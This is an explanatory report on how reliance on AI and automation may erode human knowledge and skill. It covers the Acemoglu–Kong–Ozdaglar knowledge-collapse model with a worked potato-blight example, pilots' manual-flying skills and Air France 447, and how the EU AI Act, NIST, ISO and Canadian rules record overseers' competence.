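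An encyclopaedia can lose readers without losing knowledge, as long as people keep writing it. But the Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors is still falling and that new account registrations have dropped steeply. These declines are more worrying than a loss of readers, because many editors begin as readers who notice a mistake. Wikipedia is still a working reference, while Stack Overflow's public site now gets about 32 new questions a day.

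### Learning that benefits other people

A programmer who figures out a bug gets most of her reward from fixing her own program. If she also explains the bug in public, strangers get most of the benefit. Economists call such a benefit an externality, and they expect people to do too little of anything that mainly benefits others.

People who copy rely on others to have learned, and in 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this can lead to a paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so the first people to copy do well. But the world changes, and as copying spreads, fewer people check what has changed, so copiers increasingly pass on outdated beliefs. Copying stops spreading once copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and by then the population does no better on average than it did before anyone copied.

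*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and others in which people could also copy an AI system that tracked the population's average belief. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people learned for themselves after a copied belief failed. People can do this only if they notice the failure and still know how to learn without the AI.

### How knowledge collapses in the model

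*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI can help everyone at first and later ruin their shared knowledge. A made-up example about potato growers shows how the model works.

To spray at the right time, a grower has to know how this year's blight behaves and how her own field is doing. When she walks the field, she learns mainly about her own crop, but also a little about the blight. When many growers pool what they notice, they know a good deal about the disease. But she walks for the sake of her own harvest and doesn't consider how much her reports help the others.

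An AI system then starts telling each grower how her field is doing. She sprays better but walks her field less, so next year's growers know less about blight. Knowing the state of a field is less useful to a grower who doesn't understand the disease, so those growers have even less reason to walk theirs. Knowledge collapse is the end of this cycle, a lasting state in which no general knowledge remains because learning is no longer worth the effort.

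The model treats both kinds of knowledge as estimates and measures them by their precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. If errors are typically half a unit, the precision is 4. General knowledge has precision *X*, a person's effort is *e*, and the AI adds precision τ to what she knows about her own case. Next period's general knowledge, *X*′, follows from this period's:

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ_G·*I*·*e*) + Σ²

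Here *I* is the size of the community that pools its knowledge, and λ_G is the general precision that a unit of effort yields. Σ² is the uncertainty that changes in the world, such as a new strain of blight, add each period.

People work until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

*e*^(α−1) = Δ·λ_I·*G*(*X*)·*g*(1/σ² + λ_I·*e* + τ)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and α, which must be above 1, determines how fast that cost rises. The bracket after *g* is the precision of the grower's estimate for her field. It has three parts: 1/σ², which she has without walking the field or using the AI, λ_I for each unit of effort she spends walking, and τ from the AI. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. *G*(*p*) is the chance that an estimate with precision *p* is right, and *g*(*p*) is how fast that chance rises with *p*. Δ is the extra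 value of being right about the field for someone who is already right about blight.

The errors follow a normal distribution, so *G*(*p*) = 2Φ(√*p*) − 1 and *g*(*p*) = φ(√*p*)/√*p*, where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. A more accurate AI reduces the reward for effort because *g* falls as precision rises, whereas more general knowledge increases the reward.

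### A worked example

Suppose α = 1.2, Δ = 1, λ_I = 2, 1/σ² = 0.25, λ_G·*I* = 10 and Σ² = 0.1. With Δ = 1, a decision succeeds only if the grower is right about both blight and her field. Without AI, *X* settles near 3.4. Then an AI with τ = 1 becomes permanently available.

| Period with AI | General knowledge *X* | Right about blight | Right about her field | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
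| Before AI | 3.42 | 94% | 56% | 53% |
| 1 | 3.42 | 94% | 74% | 69% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 7 | 1.19 | 72% | 74% | 53% |
| 8 | 1.07 | 70% | 74% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 52% | 74% | 38% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 26% | 74% | 19% |

The success rate jumps from 53 to 69 per cent, returns to near its old level in the seventh period, drops below it in the eighth and then falls slowly towards zero. Effort drops by 97 per cent in the first period, so the growers add almost nothing to what they know about blight while the disease keeps changing. Yet even in the hundredth period, each grower is better off using the AI, because one grower's effort could not restore what everyone used to know.

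With these numbers, general knowledge collapses if the AI's τ is above about 0.56. Below that threshold, general knowledge can settle at a lower but stable level, as long as it does not start too low.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The collapse in the example depends heavily on how strongly effort responds to reward. With α = 1.2, a 1 per cent fall in the reward makes people cut their effort by about 5 per cent. In the model, collapse can become a trap only if this figure, 1/(α − 1), is above 4. If α is 2 and everything else stays the same, the figure is 1, and the AI lowers *X* only from 4.7 to 3.9. Long-run success rises from 69 to 77 per cent, so the same AI makes people permanently better off. A far more accurate AI could still harm them, because in the model general knowledge shrinks towards zero as τ grows without limit.

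*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure this response. The fall in Stack Overflow posts does not measure it either. A programmer who stops posting may still work hard to understand a fault but keep the explanation to herself. Professions with compulsory training probably respond less, since their members have to learn whether or not it benefits them immediately.

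The model also assumes that knowing one's own case is worthless without general knowledge. Doctors who observe a patient's symptoms but don't understand the disease may be unable to help, but if an AI told the grower to spray on Tuesday, she would benefit even if she knew nothing about blight. If information about one's own case had some value by itself, people would always have a reason to make some effort, and general knowledge could not fall to zero.

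Acemoglu and colleagues could reply that AI systems learn from what people have found out, so their advice would get worse too. The formal model leaves this out because it keeps τ fixed however little people know. Worse advice would hurt users, but it would also give them a reason to return to their fields.

In the basic version, AI adds no general knowledge. An extension adds a constant amount, *s*, from data that AI generates:

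1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + λ_G·*I*·*e* + *s*) + Σ²

If *s* is above zero, general knowledge no longer disappears completely. In the worked example, an AI would need to supply only about 7 per cent of what people used to add each period to keep long-run success at 53 per cent. AI-written mathematics suggests that AI can supply such knowledge in some fields, although a proof nobody understands adds little to what people know. Theorems also don't go out of date, as knowledge about blight does, so in mathematics Σ² = 0 and general knowledge in the model never falls.

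AI might also help people pool what they learn, by finding and combining reports that no single grower would read. Another extension of the model makes *I* grow with the AI's accuracy. If *I* grows too slowly, very accurate AI still drives general knowledge towards zero. To avoid this in the example, AI's contribution to pooling would have to grow about twelvefold each time τ rises by 1. Larger communities can tolerate more accurate AI even without this help, but the benefit grows slowly. Once a community is very large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the threshold by about the same amount.

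### Should governments limit AI's accuracy?

The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes for policymakers an unusual policy that follows from the model. If knowledge has fallen too far, a government would temporarily ban AI that gives personal recommendations, so that people would have to learn again. It would then allow the AI back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. In the paper, the regulator limits accuracy by adding random errors to the recommendations.

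In the example, the limit that maximises long-run success minus a penalty for effort is about τ = 0.36. Success would then settle at about 51 per cent, slightly lower than before AI, but people would still be better off because they would make only about a third as much effort.

A ban that began in the twentieth period would at first reduce success from 38 to 24 per cent, and growers would not do better than they would have with AI until the third period of the ban. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average well-being over an unlimited future. A few bad years do not affect that average, but they would matter to people who lost their harvests.

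*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes making AI deliberately imprecise as politically and competitively infeasible, with a few exceptions. This seems right, because users would move to a company or country that ignored a limit on precision, and a hospital that knowingly used worse advice would harm patients now for an uncertain benefit to later ones. The regulator would also need to know how strongly effort responds to reward, which nobody has measured. With α at 2, the AI that caused a collapse in the example was beneficial, so a limit of 0.36 would do harm.

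Better pooling of human knowledge is a safer aim, because in the model it always makes people better off. Governments or companies could pay for public forums and for experts to check what appears there. AI companies also hold many questions of the kind people once asked in public. With the user's permission, an assistant could post a question and its solution once the user confirmed that the solution worked. Other people could read it, although the user might have learned less than if she had found the solution herself.

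### When knowledge narrows

Andrew Peterson had already used the term "knowledge collapse" for a different danger. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In his account, easily obtained AI answers draw people towards what is already common. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a resulting feedback loop in which language models tend to produce typical answers, people who use them write more typical things, and later models learn from that writing.

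Suppose gardeners know ten ways to prune an apple tree, and a chatbot usually recommends the three most popular. Asking it is much easier than searching old books, so new gardeners learn those three and write about them, and the next chatbot's training data contains even less about the other seven. The gardeners may prune very well until a new disease attacks trees pruned in those three ways. Peterson's model describes this loss of rare methods. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people instead make too little effort to keep up with the disease, however many methods they know. A chatbot that also recommended rare methods would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

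Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Epistemic Risks* that such feedback is already making the information that people and AI systems draw on less varied. This loss of variety is not inevitable, since Go openings became moderately more varied after superhuman programs arrived. Han and colleagues also found that rarely discussed subjects gained a larger share of the questions on Stack Overflow while popular ones lost share, the opposite of the narrowing Peterson describes. But the total number of questions has fallen so far that the rare subjects, taken together, almost certainly get fewer questions as well.

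## Manual flying: how an older field found and regulated skill loss

Automatic systems have flown most of each airline flight for decades. Most of these systems are simpler than modern AI but, like AI, they leave people responsible for work they rarely do themselves. Regulators treat a pilot's fading skill as a danger to passengers and check for it, whereas no authority checks whether programmers who have left Stack Overflow can still trace a fault without a chatbot.

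### The operator gets the hard cases

Engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable. As Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation*, engineers then leave the operators with the tasks they don't know how to automate. A person who once ran a chemical plant by hand now watches a control panel and takes over only when something goes wrong.

An operator in good practice can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. She also can't easily tell whether the readings are swinging because the plant is faulty or because she misjudged her last adjustment. And she takes over only when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

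The operator also has to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act at once in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, so watching the panel more closely is not much of a solution. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm fails. Some managers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

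Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. She also reports an early concern about never-skilling, which was that automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and later generations would not have those skills.

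### Sixteen airline pilots without their automation

Researchers began measuring how pilots forget before automation became the main worry. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. US rules now allow pilots at most six months of inactivity before they fly on instruments again. That limit does little to protect airline pilots' skills, because they are in the cockpit regularly but automation does much of the flying.

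*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator as their automation was removed piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They normally had an autopilot to move the controls, a flight director to show which control movements to make, and a flight management computer to follow the route. All had learned to fly without these aids, but only two said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer's route.

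The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well. When they flew an arrival by hand without the flight director, they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot, they never left the course and strayed that far from the altitude once. But when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

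They had more trouble navigating without the computer.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a serious error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a serious error. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". Nearly all the pilots could tune and reach the beacon, so they had evidently not forgotten how the equipment worked.

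The researchers also gave the pilots false instrument readings, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally identify the fault. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five of them did not compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 pilots got close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half triggered it no more than twice, and the others between 4 and 13 times. Those who said they had practised with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train for only a few familiar faults.

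About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer navigated and 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by closely following what the computer does. But the correlation could arise because easily distracted pilots make more errors, however much automation they have used.

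The experiment is weaker evidence of skill loss than its title suggests, because it tested the pilots once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had flown with less automation. Finding the point at which to abandon an approach may be harder than holding an altitude, even for a pilot who practises both. The 1971 experiment makes it more plausible that the pilots had lost skill, because it tested the same people before and after a break and found a similar difference between handling and thinking.

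### What the crew of Air France 447 did not recognise

On 1 June 2009, the crew of a night flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Airbus A330's Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, which left two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. The one at the controls raised the nose sharply. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the readings failed, and all 228 people on board died.

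The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, found that the co-pilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings but did not call for the procedure that deals with it, which was to control the plane by its pitch and engine thrust. The false readings lasted about a minute at most. By then the plane was stalling, which the co-pilots never identified. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. To recover, they would have had to lower the nose.

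The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there, although their training met the regulations. The crash therefore does not show that automation had made them forget how to fly. It is closer to never-skilling, where people never learn a skill, than to deskilling, where they lose one.

The aircraft also made the problem harder to understand. It displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director's guidance disappeared and returned several times, and may have encouraged the crew to keep the nose up. The stall warning was designed to stop when the measured speed fell too low, even if the plane was still stalled. The industry already knew that ice could block the probes. Air France had begun replacing them and had modified the first aircraft two days before the crash, but the European regulator had decided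 not to require the change.

In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose when the stall warning first went off. They knew they were taking part in an experiment, so this doesn't show that they would have saved flight 447. The BEA thought surprise played a major part in the accident and criticised training exercises for being repetitive and familiar. It recommended compulsory practice in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude, and training that takes pilots by surprise.

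BEA also explained why inspectors were unlikely to notice poor skills. French authorities made about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights, and crews knew what the inspectors wanted to see. The inspectors had made no specific criticism of the airline's crews, but an internal Air France review found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots flew poorly.

### Which rules are binding?

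The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used both recommendations and binding rules to keep up manual flying.

| Document | Legally binding? | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alert, January 2013 | No | Encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand |
| Training rule, November 2013 | Yes, with a 2019 deadline | Improve training in manual flying and monitoring |
| Safety alert, 2017 | No | Encourage proficiency in manual flying |
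| Advisory circular, November 2022 | No | Advise airlines on policy, practice and testing |

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined the early results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA estimated that automation was used for 90 per cent of flight time, but had no way to find out how often pilots flew by hand. Three years after the first alert, the FAA had not determined whether airlines were giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

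The auditors also looked at how airlines taught pilots to monitor the automation. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess this skill beyond listening for what pilots are supposed to say aloud. According to the summary of *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, the FAA agreed fully with one of the auditors' two recommendations and partly with the other.

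The audit cites one measurement of skill, a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots averaged 3.2 out of 5 on take-offs and 2.4 on flying a holding pattern. They needed a 4 to meet the FAA's standard. The study attributed the low scores partly to declining manual skills, but pilots normally fly take-offs by hand, so lack of practice can hardly be the whole explanation.

The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists manoeuvres that binding training rules require airline pilots to practise by hand. These manoeuvres include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed, and the crew of flight 447 faced both situations. The rest of the circular, which the FAA lists as active, is mostly advice. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, when conditions allow.

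The circular also warns that familiar exercises may not measure a pilot's real skill. It suggests flying a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. This tests much of the planning and tracking that Casner's pilots found difficult. A pilot who takes over only for the last few miles does little of this work.

It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable because a pilot could spend ten hours following the flight director's commands without practising navigation. But without a quota or other common measure, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether airlines have followed the advice.

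Airlines hold much of the evidence about manual skill. Under the circular, they should review test results, pilot surveys and flight data, and change their policies if they find a problem. The FAA can enforce the required training, but none of these documents shows whether pilots' manual skill has improved, because none compares it before and after the new rules. Accident figures could not show this either, because crashes are rare and better aircraft or warnings could also reduce them.

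### Accountants with no regulator

The accountants Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied could no longer manage without their automated software. According to Scientific American, they had used it without a break for more than a decade. Their case shows what can happen when nobody has to check the work. The software did not use AI, so people can evidently lose this kind of skill by relying on much simpler tools.

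A yearly exercise without the software might have revealed the loss earlier, but it is less clear whether the exercise would have been worthwhile. An accountant who gets stuck can usually finish the work tomorrow, whereas the crew of flight 447 had minutes. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes processes that people can safely shut down from those they must keep under control, such as an aircraft in flight. Firms and regulators have more reason to preserve a skill if people may need it before they have time to relearn it.

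### What carries over to AI

Bainbridge's argument applies to any AI system that handles routine cases and leaves people to deal with its failures. A lawyer who reviews an AI's contracts needs to recognise unusual clauses, but may get little practice if the system writes all the ordinary ones. Casner's results add to the concern, because pilots had most trouble with the thinking their automation did for them, and modern AI takes over thinking in far more fields. The pilots' skill at handling the controls held up better, but Casner and colleagues warn that this depends on pilots having mastered the skill first. Trainees who use AI from the start may never master the skills it takes over.

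Aviation's methods would be easiest to copy where the work resembles flying. A hospital could show endoscopists recorded videos with known polyps, including unusual ones, and count how many they find without AI. Regulators could require such drills, as aviation regulators require pilots to practise stalls. A general legal duty to have a human oversee an AI system would not by itself keep that person in practice.

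Aviation can find and regulate skill loss because pilots need licences, train in realistic simulators and have a fairly stable list of manoeuvres to master. Many other fields lack these arrangements. Anyone can write software, and the tasks change as new tools arrive. A software firm could still ask its programmers to find planted faults without AI, but there is no agreed list of the faults they should be able to find. Historians and managers would be even harder to test, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

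## What AI laws and impact assessments record about human understanding

Airlines have to train pilots to recover from a stall by hand, but laws and standards on AI rarely require anything so specific of the people who work with it. They mostly require organisations to describe the system, its risks and how it is supervised. Such a description would record a loss of human understanding only if somebody had tested for it or happened to mention it.

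The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules on supervision. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system and sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. Both have a general duty to teach their staff about AI, but stricter duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### Which uses count as high-risk

A system is generally high-risk if the Act lists its purpose, such as sorting job applications, deciding university admissions or pricing health insurance. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full list of purposes as it has stood since July 2026.

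Most of the uses of AI in the earlier sections would fall outside these rules. Coding assistants and ordinary chatbots are not on the list, so even perfect enforcement of the high-risk rules would produce no record of what programmers stopped learning when they left Stack Overflow. A chatbot that helps pupils practise mathematics is not on the list either, unless the school also uses it to evaluate what they have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home is not a deployer. The software that marks polyps would probably be high-risk, because it is a medical device.

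The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the EU's AI rules and the dates they apply. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Teaching staff about AI | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
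| 13, 14 and 26 | Information, human oversight and deployers' duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 27 | Assessing the effect on people's rights | 2 December 2027 |

Article 27 has only one date because it covers listed uses, not regulated products. So a hospital would not have to write this assessment for its polyp software.

If a provider sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private clinic that bought polyp software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to comply with Article 26.

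### Knowing about AI and knowing the field

Article 4 requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its benefits and dangers. An endoscopist could learn from a good course that the software often misses flat growths, and so know to look for them more carefully. But the course would not show whether she could still recognise one.

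The earlier wording was stronger, requiring organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council said that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That concern is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but the softer wording also covers a law firm whose junior staff draft everything with AI, and that firm is unlikely to have any other duty under the Act to check what those staff know.

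Even under the stronger wording, Article 4 did not require organisations to measure what their employees knew about AI, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidance. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, national authorities were due to start enforcing the article on 3 August 2026, a week after the softer wording took effect.

Lawyers still advise firms to keep evidence of training. An article on Mondaq recommends an internal record of all training in case an inspector asks for it, and suggests that a short, documented competency test will usually be appropriate. A firm that follows this advice will know who attended and who passed, but not whether the training worked in practice. Interface, a policy group, reports that nobody has published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. The group wants the required knowledge to be measurable and to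 depend on each worker's role.

### What goes into the file of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system writes most of the documents before anyone uses the system. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits and include, where applicable, "information to enable deployers to interpret the output". These instructions can help people understand the system. A hospital might learn from them, for example, that the provider tested the software on few patients under 40. But the provider writes them for all its customers and cannot know how skilled one hospital's staff are or will be in five years.

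Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article is unusual in naming this tendency, automation bias. The provider must also assess in its technical file which oversight measures the system needs. The file records what the design allows a competent person to do, but it doesn't show whether the person on duty is competent.

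Awareness of automation bias may not protect people from it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5 per cent were attributable to automation bias. This is a share of errors, not of all scans, so it does not show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI. A deployer could test its overseers for the same effect, but Article 14 does not require it to.

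Article 26 comes closest to requiring verifiable understanding. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also monitor how the system operates and tell affected workers before introducing it. But the article sets no test of competence and no date for rechecking it, so a deployer's evidence of competence could consist of job descriptions and course certificates from the year the system was introduced.

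Face recognition has a stricter rule. Before a deployer acts on the system's identification of someone, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately, and the system's logs must record who these reviewers were. National or EU law can waive this for the police and border authorities. Two reviewers may catch more errors than one if both can still compare faces well, but the logs would not show how often they were right.

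Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The assessment sets out whom the system may harm and how, and must include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures". The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must send the results to the authorities and update the assessment if they find that one of its elements has changed.

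An assessment made for a system's first use probably comes too early to detect a loss of skill. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) divides work with AI into four stages and places the erosion of people's capabilities in the last one, after a system has become part of the organisation's routine. An updated assessment could detect the loss, but only if the deployer noticed that something had changed.

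### Three years at a health insurer

Suppose a health insurer uses AI to propose premiums, and employees review every proposal. The system handles 20,000 applications a year and gets 1,000 wrong. At first the reviewers catch 600 of the errors. After three years of approving proposals that are nearly always right, they catch only 200, so the number of customers who pay a wrong premium rises from 400 to 800 a year.

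Very little in the insurer's file would have to change. The provider's instructions would still be accurate, because the system is the same, and the reviewers would still have their certificates. The impact assessment would still correctly state that an employee looks at every proposal and has the power to reject it.

The system's logs could contain a clue if they show how often reviewers rejected a proposal. But the insurer, like the manager of the claims reviewers, could mistake a fall in rejections for an improvement in the system. The insurer may also lack the earlier figures, because the change takes three years and the Act requires deployers to keep logs for a minimum of only six months.

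An investigation into a serious incident might reveal a loss of skill. Providers must report these incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. An investigator who asked why no reviewer had caught the error could discover that the reviewers no longer knew how to price a policy. However, the Act defines an incident by what the AI system did and the harm that followed, so a report could describe the faulty proposal without mentioning the reviewers' loss of skill.

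### ISO, NIST and Canada

Organisations outside the EU, and many within it, also use voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, advises organisations to document reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, and to consider when in the system's life to repeat the assessment. An assessor who had read about the Polish endoscopists could list deskilling as a foreseeable harm, while one who thought only of patients might leave it out. The standard allows either, because it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

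The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is more direct. One of its items is that processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency" be "defined, assessed, and documented". This means proficiency with the AI system's performance and trustworthiness, which is closer to AI literacy than to knowledge of medicine or insurance. An organisation could still read the item broadly, because an operator who knows nothing about a disease can hardly judge whether a diagnosis of it is trustworthy.

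NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests actions for some of the framework's items. Under operator proficiency, it suggests testing people's proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to an unaided test. A hospital that followed the suggestion would have one score for its doctors and another for its software, and would notice if the doctors' score fell while the software's rose. But NIST does not define what the human test should contain or how often to repeat it, and nobody has to run one.

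Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions, wholly or in part. Officials answer a long questionnaire, and the resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels. They must say whether the system will replace human decisions that take judgement or discretion, which identifies the work where a loss of practice would matter most. They must also say whether the department will log "the instances when overrides were performed". Such a log would have the same weakness as the health insurer's log.

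Departments must publish the results of the Canadian assessment and review them on a schedule, so it is better suited to catching slow changes than an assessment that a deployer writes before first use. The directive that requires the assessment also requires training for higher-impact systems. At the highest impact level, the training must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed it, but it can do this without checking whether they could still decide a case themselves.

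### The International AI Safety Report and system cards

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses skills as part of the risks to human autonomy. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. Caution about this evidence is justified, because much of it comes from short experiments or studies with no comparison group. The report informs governments about the risk but does not require any organisation to look for it.

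When AI developers release new models, they publish system cards that describe what a model can do, how it behaves in safety tests and how people might misuse it. The cards released in 2026 still mainly described the models, and testing users without AI help is not a standard part of them.

Some cards have included experiments on people. For its Claude Opus 4 card in 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, by comparing them with people who had only the internet. Those with the model kept it throughout, so their scores measured what they could do with its help. This was the right measure for that danger, because an attacker would keep the model too.

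Developers can run unaided tests too. Shen and Tamkin did so in their experiment with the Trio library, part of which took place at Anthropic. Their research paper covers an assistant based on an older OpenAI model, and customers comparing this year's coding assistants won't find a similar figure for each one.

### Do the rules assume a competence that AI wears away?

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that Articles 4 and 14 treat the overseer's competence as stable. A more capable system gives overseers less practice, so they may become less able to notice when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts this more strongly: "Oversight degrades the overseer." *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, and concludes that organisations must invest in maintaining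 that expertise over the long term.

The strong version of this claim goes further than the evidence. Experienced endoscopists in Norway and Japan showed no clear fall in detection after working with AI, and the fall in Poland may have had other causes. The effect probably also depends on how an organisation arranges the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve every decision, people who monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, and people who only set goals and review overall results. A reviewer who works out her own answer before approving each decision gets regular practice, while one who steps in twice a month gets very little and is likely to see the hard cases, as Bainbridge observed of automated factories.

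But the criticism holds even if most overseers keep their skills. Under the rules, the authorities cannot tell whether the insurer's reviewers have got worse, because its file would look the same either way.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it already forbids incompetent oversight. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence throughout their time in the job, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets an overseer as someone who is prepared to intervene and able to reduce the risks, which excludes a person who approves everything without real judgement. The insurer would then be breaking the law by the third year, and the authorities would only need to enforce it.

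This reply is convincing if "necessary competence" includes knowledge of the field. The Act does not spell that out, but this reading seems stronger, because the Act gives overseers the power to override the system to prevent harm, and an employee who cannot recognise a wrong premium cannot use that power sensibly. A deployer could still argue that its staff need only know how to operate the system and read its output, and an authority or a court would have to decide. The duty does not apply to any insurer until December 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether a human is really able to take over.

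Enforcement would also require evidence that the Act does not tell anyone to collect. An inspector can ask for a training certificate, but it shows only what an employee knew on the day of the course. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites Articles 14 and 26 alongside a US rule that airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The aviation rule is easier to check because an inspector can count landings, although they are only a rough guide to skill. To check "necessary competence" in a similar way, somebody would first have to decide what an overseer of a particular system must be able to do.

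Some deployers may produce the missing evidence anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. If the insurer ran that exercise every year and kept the scores, it would see its reviewers go from catching three in five errors to one in five. It could then offer them practice without the system, as the World Economic Forum piece proposes. The Act permits all of this, but an insurer that doesn't want to know how well its reviewers catch errors can meet the paperwork requirements without doing any of it.

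### What each record contains

| Instrument | Who writes the record | What it captures | Repeated over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers, in any form they choose | Training about AI, if they keep a record | No set interval |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | The system's limits, how to interpret it and how people can oversee it | Provider keeps the technical file up to date |
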